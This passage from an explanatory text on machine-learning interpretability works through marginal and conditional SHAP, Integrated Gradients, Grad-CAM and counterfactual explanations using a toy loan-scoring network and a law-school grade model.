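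E stands for the average. The marginal version combines an applicant's income of 6 with repayment scores from everybody. The conditional version combines it only with repayment scores from people whose income is also 6. Many authors call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational", but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) calls the marginal version "random" and reserves "interventional" for replacements that follow a causal model of the data.

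The two versions agree if the features are independent, and differ most clearly when one feature duplicates another. For example, a model might output x1 and ignore x2, where x2 always equals x1. Both features are 6 for the person in question, and the average is 4.

| Known features | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 4 | 4 |
| x1 | 6 | 6 |
| x2 | 4 | 6 |
| both | 6 | 6 |

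Only the row for x2 differs. In the marginal version, knowing x2 doesn't affect the replacement for x1, which still averages 4. In the conditional version, if x2 is 6, x1 must be 6 too. The credits are (2, 0) in the marginal version and (1, 1) in the conditional version, where whichever feature comes first in the order accounts for the full 2 points.

### True to the model or true to the data

The example adapts one from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They regard the conditional result as plainly wrong, since x2 has no influence on the output. They distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. A person's income and repayment may affect each other in complicated ways, but the entered numbers are the only causes of the program's output, and any of them can be changed without changing the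 rest. They therefore find the effect of an entered number by setting it and leaving the distribution of the others unchanged, as the marginal version does.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but these are hard to estimate, so they assumed independent features and computed marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages in the first place, and that researchers who try to improve it by estimating the conditional averages more accurately are making it worse.

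Sundararajan and Najmi found the same fault in practice. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used three of the ten features. Conditional SHAP nevertheless gave credit to the other seven. An auditor who sees credit for a protected attribute could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

They also noticed a purely statistical problem, which arises when nobody else in the bank's data has exactly the applicant's income or repayment score. Either number is then enough to single out the applicant, so the feature that comes first in the order always gets all the credit. If the average score is 3, income and repayment get −0.5 each, however the network uses them. Averaging over people with similar values instead of identical ones avoids this, but the credits then depend on how similar the values have to be.

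The argument against marginal replacement is that it creates inputs that never occur. In the copied-feature example, it combines an x1 of 6 with an x2 of 4, although the two features are always equal. This does no harm for the model that outputs x1. But another model, 10x1 − 9x2, gives the same output whenever the features are equal, so the two models are indistinguishable on real data. For a linear model, the marginal credit of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so the credits for the second model are 20 and −18. The conditional credits are still (1, 1). One can defend 20 and −18 as a correct description of the formula, but they describe its behavior on inputs it will never receive.

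This problem is worse for a trained network, because its behaviour on such inputs is largely accidental. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third being the product of the other two. Replacing only the third almost always produces an impossible combination, and the model has learned little about how to respond to it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland, who developed ways of estimating conditional averages, object to marginal replacement in risk management for this reason.

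Kumar and colleagues side with neither camp. Besides the problem of impossible inputs, they show that conditional credits depend on how many features are counted. Suppose nearly all of the bank's applicants are at (1, 1), and income and repayment are independent. The value function is then almost the same as in the comparison with (1, 1), and (6, 2) again gets about 0.5 for each feature. Now add a third column that duplicates the repayment score. Income gets 1 point of credit whenever it isn't first, in two thirds of the orders. Each copy of repayment gets 1 point only when it comes directly after income and before the other copy, in one order in six. Income's credit rises to 0.67 and repayment's total falls to 0.33, although the applicants and the network's answers for them have not changed. If one of the duplicates were a protected attribute and the other a harmless-looking stand-in for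 it, two audits of the same model could produce different figures depending on which columns they included.

Kumar and colleagues discuss one remedy that uses causal knowledge to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. A feature that merely repeats an earlier one then receives no credit. This method deliberately abandons symmetry. It also makes the result depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation.

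*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that both versions are legitimate for different purposes. Marginal credits go only to features that the model uses, so the paper calls them true to the model. It describes conditional credits as true to the data because correlated features share them.

They tested the idea on two tasks. For one, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict who would default. They ranked each applicant's features by the credit each received, then set the top features to their average values, one after another, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was nearly inevitable, because a feature's marginal credit in a linear model is the change that results from setting it to its average. The test therefore favors marginal SHAP, which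 computes that same quantity.

For their other task, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Then they trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking genes by conditional credit found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal credit, because a gene the model left out could still get credit through its correlation with one it used. But training a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes and explaining it with marginal SHAP worked about as well, and took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional estimates.

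For a person whom a bank has refused, marginal credits with a well-chosen reference seem the better default, because crediting a feature that the model ignores would lead the applicant to improve something that doesn't affect the score. Conditional credits instead reflect what an observer can infer about the likely score from a feature's value. They can help detect stand-ins for a protected attribute, although Chen and colleagues concede that ordinary correlation analysis can do this too. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes a decomposition that covers both versions. For the copied feature, one could report the marginal credits (2, 0) and, separately, the shift of (−1, 1) that correlation adds.

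*Local Additive Feature Attribution* says that the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. Readers therefore can't properly interpret a SHAP chart that doesn't state the reference data and the kind of replacement.

### Computing the credits

Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, so thirty features have more than a billion. If the user averages over 100 background cases, the network has to run 100 times for nearly every coalition. The conditional version is even harder, because each set of known features requires its own conditional distribution. Even for linear models with n normally distributed features, the exact method of Chen and colleagues takes time proportional to n³ × 2ⁿ. But most of that work doesn't depend on the input, so they do it once and reuse the results for every explanation.

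One way to save time is to sample a random order of the features, add them one by one, and record how much each changes the score. A single order requires scoring only n + 1 coalitions and gives one estimate for every feature. The average of these estimates over many orders approaches each feature's Shapley value.

KernelSHAP uses LIME's regression instead. Lundberg and Lee proved that a weighted least-squares fit returns exactly the Shapley values if it covers all coalitions, has no complexity penalty and gives a copy with s of the n features switched on the weight

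π(s) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from n. With four features, copies with one feature on get a weight of 3 / (4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25, copies with two get 3 / (6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125, and copies with three get 0.25 again. With none or all of the features on, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice this means that the surrogate must match the model exactly on the reference and on the original input, which guarantees local accuracy.

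When (6, 2) is compared with (1, 1), the constant must be 1, the score of the reference, and the two credits must add up to 1 so that the total is 2. The remaining copies, (6, 1) and (1, 2), each have a score of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The surrogate predicts 1 + φ1 for (6, 1) and 1 + φ2 for (1, 2), so the weighted error is 0.5φ1² + 0.5φ2². Since the credits must add up to 1, this error is smallest when both are 0.5.

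Unlike LIME's kernel, the Shapley kernel is symmetric, so it gives a copy with only one feature on the same weight as a copy with only one feature off. KernelSHAP is therefore not local in LIME's sense, since inputs close to the reference get as much weight as inputs close to the applicant.

With many features, KernelSHAP also has to sample, and its results vary between runs as LIME's do. Lundberg and Lee compared the methods on decision trees, repeating each estimate 200 times. With the same number of model evaluations, KernelSHAP came closer to the correct values than sampling random feature orders, especially when its regression included a penalty that favoured using few features. LIME's exponential kernel sometimes gave different answers altogether, and for one tree the 2016 paper reports effects with the opposite sign.

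When the user has access to the network's internals, DeepSHAP is faster. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method that compares every unit's value with its value on a reference input. DeepSHAP divides the change in each unit among that unit's own inputs and then works backwards from the score to the features, multiplying the ratios along each path. The loan network, with (1, 1) as the reference, is small enough to follow:

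1. The applicant's income is 5 higher than the reference's, so h1 rises by 5, and all of this is due to income.
2. The quantity inside the second ReLU, x1 − x2, rises from 0 to 4. Income contributes 5 and repayment −1. The ReLU's output also rises by 4, so h2 inherits these contributions unchanged.
3. The score is h1 − h2. Income gets 5 − 5 = 0, and repayment gets 0 − (−1) = 1.

DeepSHAP's credits are thus 0 and 1, while the exact Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5. The total is correct, but DeepSHAP treats each ReLU as a straight line between its value on the reference and its value on the applicant, so it does not account for the fact that neither improvement helps alone. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that DeepSHAP's result can also depend on how the network arranges its calculation. For the product of three features, all changing from 0 to 1, the Shapley values are one third each. DeepSHAP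 gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies features 1 and 2 first, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it starts with features 2 and 3. Integrated Gradients also needs access to the network, but its result depends only on the function that the network computes.

TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to avoid sampling, but it doesn't apply to neural networks. More computation only brings an estimate closer to the exact Shapley values, and *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even the exact values can assign importance to features that are irrelevant to a prediction.

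### Interactions between features

SHAP also loses information when it reduces a score to one number per feature. The credits of 0.5 and 0.5 in the comparison with (1, 1) come entirely from an interaction, since income and repayment raise the score only together. The Shapley value splits this joint effect equally between them. A model that added 0.1 points for each unit of income and 0.5 for each unit of repayment would get the same credits, even though raising income alone would raise its score.

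Kumar and colleagues show that if a model multiplies independent features whose averages are all 0, every feature gets the same share of the output, regardless of its own value.

An explanation can instead list interactions separately. The interaction between two features is the effect of adding both, minus the effects of adding each alone. For (6, 2) this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 in the comparison with (1, 1), and −2 − 0 − (−2) = 0 in the comparison with (4, 4), where adding repayment alone has the full effect of −2. The number of combinations is again the obstacle, since a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples. SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods from 2025, make it feasible to search for interactions by assuming that only a small fraction of the possible ones matter.

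## Using gradients when the network is open

LIME and KernelSHAP have to run a network many times for each explanation because they use only its outputs. A user who also has the weights can compute the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes. Training already requires gradients, so standard software can compute them by backpropagation. This method works backwards from the score through the layers and finds the rates for all features in one pass.

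The score is h1 − h2. For the applicant (6, 2), one more point of income raises both h1 and h2 by 1, so the gradient for income is 1 − 1 = 0. One more point of repayment does not change h1 and lowers h2 by 1, so the gradient for repayment is 0 − (−1) = 1.

Someone without the weights could get the same answer by submitting (6.1, 2) and (6, 2.1), which score 2 and 2.1. So for a plain gradient, access to the weights mostly saves time. The saving is small when it avoids only two extra queries, but a 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, each needing its own query. The gradient also doesn't show how the network is built, since the two loan networks with different hidden units have the same gradient at (6, 2).

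### Saliency maps and saturation

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the gradient to draw saliency maps of photographs. For images close to a given photograph, the network's score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights given by the gradient. Each pixel's brightness in the map is the largest absolute weight among its three colour channels. The brightest pixels are those where a small change affects the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected them to lie on the object. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their network had learned only from image labels, whereas the winning method was fully supervised.

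A gradient describes only small changes. For (6, 2) it makes income look irrelevant, yet a fall in income from 6 to 1 would halve the score. Researchers call this problem saturation. The feature has reached a level beyond which the score is flat, so its gradient is 0 even though the score depends on it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though only x could have raised the output.

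Image networks saturate too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots a network's output as a blank image gradually becomes a photograph. The output for the correct class rises early and then flattens, so the gradient at the full photograph may be small even for pixels that matter.

Gradients of deep networks are also noisy. SmoothGrad averages them over copies of the input with random noise added, which gives cleaner maps. This helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to move the input out of the flat region. For the loan applicant, noise of a few tenths of a point would still give income an average gradient of 0.

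### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed adding up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the input x. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives feature i the credit

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) × ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The integral is the feature's average gradient along the line, and the bracket in front is the feature's total change along it. The credits add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, which corresponds to SHAP's local accuracy.

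The line from the reference (1, 1) to the applicant (6, 2) passes through the points (1 + 5α, 1 + α). Income exceeds repayment everywhere after the start, so the gradient is 0 for income and 1 for repayment. The credits are therefore 5 × 0 = 0 for income and 1 × 1 = 1 for repayment, whereas the Shapley values were 0.5 each.

The results differ because the methods follow different paths. The Shapley values average over two paths, one for each order of changing the features. The path through (6, 1) gives the whole point to repayment, and the path through (1, 2) gives it to income. Integrated Gradients raises both features together, so it never reaches an input where income limits the score.

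| Reference input | Integrated Gradients (income, repayment) | Shapley values (income, repayment) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 4) | 0, −2 | 0, −2 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss nearly the same case, a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with (0, 0) as the reference. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, but averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, also treats them alike.

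The row for (1, 1) also shows that Integrated Gradients does not always fix saturation. Income gets 0, just as it did from the plain gradient, because the score is flat in income along the whole line. The result is also sensitive to the choice of reference. From (1, 1.5), income is the smaller number for the first ninth of the line, so it gets a credit of 0.56 and the other feature gets 0.44. The method does guarantee credit to a feature if it is the only one that differs from the reference and the score differs too, as with (1, 2).

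Software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points or a similar approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the credits add up to the difference in score. This matters because some users take far fewer steps. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), for example, uses eight when applying the method to models that process both images and text. On the loan network with the reference (1, 2), eight evenly spaced steps would give income a credit of 0.625 instead of 1, and the error would show up in the check because the total would be too low.

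### Choosing a reference image

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a reference that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. But each credit includes the factor xi − x′i, so a black pixel gets exactly 0 when the reference is black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* demonstrates this with a killer whale, whose black parts get no credit. The same problem occurs in tabular data when zero is a meaningful value. A blood sugar level of 0 would be life-threatening, but it would get no credit if the reference were all zeros.

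Any single colour has this problem. A blurred copy of the photograph mostly avoids it, but favours edges and fine texture, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred. Random noise doesn't favour one colour, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance. Expected Gradients averages the credits over many references, usually drawn from the training data. With the three loan references counted equally, it gives income 0.33 and repayment −0.33. These sum to 0, the difference between the applicant's score and the references' average score. Averaging removes the dependence on one colour, but it needs more samples to give a stable result and can hide the most useful comparison, as it did with SHAP.

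The choice of reference image affects how well Integrated Gradients scores in tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applied the method to 500 photographs and scored the maps with DiffID, which inserts and deletes the highest-ranked pixels and records how the output changes. The score was 0.156 with a reference of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. These scores don't establish a general ranking of references, because the paper promotes a rival method and its test also needs a replacement for the deleted pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of replacement changes which attribution method performs best in deletion tests.

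Picard and colleagues also fed a network images made up only of the replacement. For most kinds of replacement, the network still predicted some class with confidence. An image that looks empty to a person may therefore contain evidence that affects the network's score, so it is worth running the reference through the network before using it.

One also cannot choose a reference by picking the map that looks most sensible. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a network trained on images of handwritten digits in which the top left corner revealed the correct label. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network at all, traced the digits neatly. Expected Gradients highlighted the corner, which the network relied on.

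### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) lies between decision-level explanation and internal interpretation, because it uses a hidden layer but reports a region of the input. It was designed for convolutional networks, whose hidden layers consist of feature maps, grids that record how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer, computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in each map, and averages these gradients into one weight per map. It then adds up the weighted maps, sets negative totals to 0 and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Before enlargement, the value at position (i, j) is ReLU(Σk αk × Ak(i, j)), where Ak is a feature map and αk its weight. The result is coarse, often 14 × 14 or 7 × 7 cells before enlargement, but it differs clearly between classes. Grad-CAM does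 not explain what pattern each map represents.

Grad-CAM's averaging step can mislead. Suppose a feature map has the value 1 in two places, and the gradient is 2 in one and 0 in the other. The average is 1, so Grad-CAM marks both places equally, although only one affects the score. Draelos and Carin identified this fault in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020). They proposed multiplying each value by its own gradient, which gives 2 and 0. They prove that when a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps, the corrected map marks only places that raise the score.

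### Gradients or perturbation

Gradients are most useful when there are many features. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that computing Shapley values for a 100 × 100 image takes about 10,000 runs of the network for each order in which the pixels are added. LIME avoids this by grouping pixels into patches, which makes the explanation less detailed.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, timed 13 attribution methods on eight image networks. A plain gradient took 32 milliseconds on average and Grad-CAM 27, while LIME took about 1.5 seconds and occlusion, which slides a blank square over the image, took 11 seconds. Integrated Gradients needed 0.48 seconds, only about a third of LIME's time. (Small differences in these timings mean little: SmoothGrad, which averages several gradients, came out faster than a single one.)

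Perturbation is the only option when a model's owner gives access only to its outputs. Unlike gradients, it also works on a yes-or-no decision without the underlying score. The bank's approval changes from no to yes at a score of 3 and is constant on either side, so its gradient is 0 for almost every applicant.

Gradients are less suited to discrete inputs. If a feature records whether an applicant owns a home, the gradient describes the effect of a small change, such as from 1 to 1.01, which no applicant can make. The same problem arises with text. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradients describe the effect of small changes to those numbers, but the points between the embeddings of "good" and "bad" don't correspond to words. Integrated Gradients often starts from embeddings of zeros,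 which Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge is not a valid text. They found that the method works anyway, and suggest that this is because training leaves unimportant words with small embeddings. In one of their tests, it revealed that a network for classifying questions wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

Deleting a word directly tests a change that a reader can understand, but the resulting text may be unlike anything in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects to both gradients and perturbations such as deletion. It argues that a gradient fails to predict the effect of changes as large as those people have in mind, and that perturbation measures the model's response to off-distribution inputs. On this view, masking words is a fair test only if the model saw masked text during training.

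### Evidence from transformers

Most of these methods date from the time of convolutional networks. Transformers, which now dominate both vision and language, split the input into patches or tokens and combine information between them using a mechanism called attention. Nishankar and colleagues used 1,000 photographs to test whether results from convolutional networks also hold for transformers. The table gives the share of maps whose brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. A random point falls inside the box 61% of the time.

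| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | EfficientViT-B2 (simplified attention) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

On the standard transformer, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients barely beat chance. Grad-CAM did well there but failed on EfficientViT, where the attention mechanism spreads information so evenly that the last layer no longer preserves its location. Nishankar and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of the map that lies within the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM's lead mostly disappeared under this measure, and none of the methods they scored with it exceeded 0.60.

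These figures measure where the maps point, not whether they are faithful to the model. A faithful map of the husky classifier would mark the snow and fail this test. Nishankar and colleagues did include a measure of faithfulness, but it could not distinguish the methods, so their benchmark doesn't show which maps are right. It does show that a method's good record on convolutional networks is no reason to trust it on a transformer. Transformers also reduce the maps' resolution. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses gradients to trace predictions back to pixels in training images, reports that the transformer's grid of 16 × 16-pixel patches is visible in its maps.

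For text, whether gradients are more faithful than attention weights depends on the model and the language. *ICE* (2026) compared the two methods on seven language models in six languages. Gradients were clearly more faithful for one model in French (73.4% against 59.6%), while attention was slightly more faithful for another in German (82.7% against 80.4%). The scores also depended on how the test altered the text. The differences were about 2 percentage points or less on long film reviews, compared with nearly 12 on short ones. This is a problem because gradients should be most useful on long texts, where SHAP needs much more computation (*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, 2026).

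Newer methods adapt gradients to models that generate text. Grad-ELLM, from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), combines gradient-based weights for hidden channels, much like Grad-CAM's, with the attention each token receives. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second-order terms, which measure how the gradient itself changes, and reports the best results on five measures of faithfulness in its own tests. Second-order terms help where a score curves, but the score around the applicant (6, 2) is exactly flat in income, so they would not help that applicant, who still needs to know how far repayment has to rise.

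## Finding the smallest change that alters the decision

If the income of applicant (6, 2) stays at 6, raising the repayment score from 2 to 3 lifts the network's score from 2 to the bank's threshold of 3, and no smaller change is enough. The input (6, 3) is therefore a counterfactual example for this refusal. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people explanations of this kind. Each explanation gives the values that led to the result and other values that would have changed it if everything else had stayed the same. In their example, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

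For the applicant (2, 2), changing only one feature would not lead to approval, because the other would still limit the score to 2. Both features have to rise, and the nearest approved input is (3, 3), an increase of 1 in each.

The answer "repayment 3" is guaranteed to work only if everything else stays the same. It doesn't help the applicant (6, 2) if their income has fallen below 3 when they reapply. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, call an answer weakly valid if it changes the decision when inserted into the original input, and strongly valid if it does so whatever the other features are. "Repayment 3" is therefore only weakly valid. Amgoud and Cooper also prove that no method can always find a strongly valid answer made up entirely of new values.

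### Searching for the nearest approved input

Training adjusts a network's weights while the examples stay fixed. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input x′ to solve

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the network's score for the changed input x′, y′ is the target score, and d is the distance between x′ and the original input x. The weight λ sets how heavily missing the target counts. In practice, the algorithm solves for x′, then increases λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

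For (6, 2), let the target be 3 and the distance be the change in repayment. With λ = 1, the method settles on a repayment score of 2.5, because going any higher would increase the distance by more than it reduced the error. With λ = 10 the score is 2.95, and with λ = 100 it is 2.995. The score approaches 3 without reaching it, so a bank that uses this method has to aim slightly above its threshold or round up, or applicants who follow its advice will be refused again.

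Wachter and colleagues run the search with Adam, a standard gradient-based training algorithm. Such a search can get stuck at an input that no small change improves, even though a better answer exists elsewhere. They therefore start from several random inputs and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative answers.

The person who receives a counterfactual explanation doesn't need to know anything about the network. The search for the counterfactual uses the network's gradients, so it is easiest for the model's owner. An outsider can instead submit changed applications and see whether the decision changes, which is practical when there are only a few features.

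### Distance, and an experiment with law students

"Smallest" has no meaning until somebody decides how a point of income compares with a point of repayment. Wachter and colleagues suggest the distance

d(x, x′) = Σ |xk − x′k| / MADk

MADk is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of people in the data from the median person. If five applicants have incomes of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9, the median is 4, the distances from it are 3, 2, 0, 2 and 5, and the MAD is 2. Raising income by one point then costs 0.5. Changes are cheap in features that vary a lot between people, and extreme cases have little influence, since the MAD would still be 2 if the top income were 900. (The formula breaks down for a yes-or-no feature on which more than half the people agree, because its MAD is 0.)

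Minimising the sum of absolute differences, called the L1 distance, also tends to change few features. Suppose a score rises by 3 for each unit of one feature and by 2 for each unit of another, and has to rise by 6. The smallest change by L1 distance is two units of the stronger feature and none of the weaker. A sum of squared differences penalises one large change more than two moderate ones, so the smallest change by that measure is about 1.4 units of the stronger feature and 0.9 of the weaker. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) lists sparsity, meaning few changed features, among the properties that make a counterfactual easier to interpret.

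To show how much the distance matters, Wachter and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 units each to predict law students' first-year grades. Its inputs were each student's race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the admission test, the LSAT. For five students, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict 0, which meant an average grade. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black.

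| Student | Prediction | Squared distance | Squared distance, race forced to 0 or 1 | L1 distance with MAD, race forced to 0 or 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White, GPA 3.1, LSAT 39.0 | 0.17 | GPA 3.0, LSAT 39.0, race 0.3 | GPA 1.5, LSAT 38.4 | LSAT 34.0 |
| White, GPA 3.7, LSAT 48.0 | 0.54 | GPA 3.5, LSAT 47.9, race 0.9 | GPA −1.6, LSAT 45.9 | LSAT 32.4 |
| Black, GPA 3.3, LSAT 28.0 | −0.77 | GPA 3.5, LSAT 28.1, race −0.3 | GPA 5.3, LSAT 28.9, white | LSAT 33.5, white |
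| Black, GPA 2.4, LSAT 28.5 | −0.83 | GPA 2.6, LSAT 28.6, race −0.4 | GPA 4.8, LSAT 29.4, white | LSAT 35.8, white |
| White, GPA 2.7, LSAT 18.3 | −0.57 | GPA 2.9, LSAT 18.4, race −1.0 | GPA 8.4, LSAT 20.6 | LSAT 34.9 |

With the plain squared distance, the search treats race as a continuous variable and returns meaningless values such as 0.3 and −0.4. To prevent this, Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer answer. The race values then made sense, but one student would have needed an impossible GPA of −1.6 and another 8.4.

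The last column helps explain these GPAs. For a white student, an average prediction requires an LSAT score of 35.8 with a GPA of 2.4, but only 32.4 with a GPA of 3.7, so one GPA point affects the network's prediction as much as about 2.6 LSAT points. The plain squared distance counts a GPA point and an LSAT point as equally large changes. Minimizing it therefore changes GPA about 2.6 times as much as the LSAT score, although GPAs vary far less between students. When Wachter and colleagues divided each squared difference by the feature's spread, GPA stayed within its usual range. With the weighted L1 distance, GPA did not change, and the answers changed only the LSAT score, plus race for the two black students.

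All these counterfactuals come from the same network, and the ones found with the L1 distance are no more faithful to it than the others. The choice of distance measure alone determines whether a student hears about grades or about the admission test.

For both black students, the nearest counterfactual with an average prediction changes their race to white, so the network's prediction depends on race. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Among the white students, each LSAT point changes the prediction by about 0.034. The counterfactual for the black student with a prediction of −0.77 adds 5.5 LSAT points, which accounts for only about 0.19 of the shortfall. Race accounts for the other 0.58, as much as 17 LSAT points, and the second black student's figures also give 0.58. Yet the explanation "if your LSAT was 33.5, and you were white" lists the two changes without showing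 that the change in race has three times the effect.

Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that changes race shows that the decision depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race is irrelevant. None of the final counterfactuals for the white students mentions race, although they come from the same network. An auditor who saw only those could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use race.

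### Counterfactual and adversarial examples

Researchers were already using almost the same search to fool image classifiers. The DeepFool algorithm, for instance, looks for the smallest change to a photograph that makes a network assign it to another class. The result is called an adversarial example, which Wachter and colleagues regard as essentially a counterfactual. Adversarial examples typically differ from the original images in many pixels, by amounts people can barely see.

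One way to distinguish adversarial examples from other counterfactuals is to check whether the classifier is right about the changed input. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) reports a definition from earlier work, in which adversarial examples are the counterfactuals that the model misclassifies. By this definition, the counterfactual (6, 3) is an adversarial example if people with an income of 6 and a repayment score of 3 generally default on their loans, but not if they generally repay them. The search can't determine which is true, because that depends on the borrowers and not on the network.

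An explanation also has to be understandable. Suppose that adding either snow behind a husky or a faint pattern of noise makes the classifier from the LIME experiment label the image "wolf". Both results are faithful to the classifier, but only the snow helps a person understand what it has learned. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues suspected that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concluded that counterfactuals would not reliably explain image classifications until researchers could describe that space better.

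Restricting the search to realistic inputs makes the counterfactuals more readable, but it can hide a weakness. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that a model may have plausible counterfactuals and still be highly vulnerable to implausible ones. They therefore change how the model is trained instead of restricting the search. During training, they generate counterfactuals for some of the examples and penalise the network if the finished ones look unlike real members of the target class. They use the unfinished ones as adversarial examples that the network must learn to resist. In their experiments, this reduced the implausibility of counterfactuals by up to 90% and made the models more robust to adversarial examples.

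### Answers that a person can use

The nearest answer may name the one thing that an applicant cannot change. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal and colleagues introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), therefore returns several answers, c1 to ck, at once. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives its objective as

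minimise (1/k) Σ yloss(f(ci), y) + (λ1/k) Σ dist(ci, x) − λ2 × diversity(c1, …, ck)

The first term penalises answers that do not produce the desired decision y, and the middle term penalises distance from the original input. Diversity is the determinant of a table of the similarities between each pair of answers. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical and close to 1 if they have little in common. DiCE is still a standard point of comparison, for example in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026).

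A diverse set of counterfactuals cannot help the applicant (6, 2), because every approved input has a repayment score of at least 3. It would help if the bank's network added the two features together, since a higher income could then make up for a low repayment score.

A nearby answer can also be out of reach. Poyiadzi, De Bie, Flach and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double their salary, which may be hard without first gaining skills. Their algorithm, FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), looks for a path of small, realistic steps:

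1. Treat every training example as a point in a network of paths, and connect similar examples.
2. Remove the connections that would require impossible changes.
3. Give each remaining connection a length that is greater where data are sparse.
4. Find the approved example with the shortest path from the applicant.

*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) gives the length of a connection as the integral of −log p along it, where p is the density of the data. A step of length 1 counts as about 0.7 where the density is 0.5, and 4.6 where it is 0.01. At these densities, the algorithm will therefore choose a path through common cases over one through rare cases, even if it is six times as long. Memory use grows with the square of the number of training examples, so *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) ran FACE on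 only a sample of its data.

FACE can only suggest examples that already exist, which helps little with photographs because no collection contains the same husky in front of every background. Other methods use a generative model, a network trained to produce new examples that resemble its training data. They search by varying the numbers from which the model builds an image, so the candidates look like photographs.

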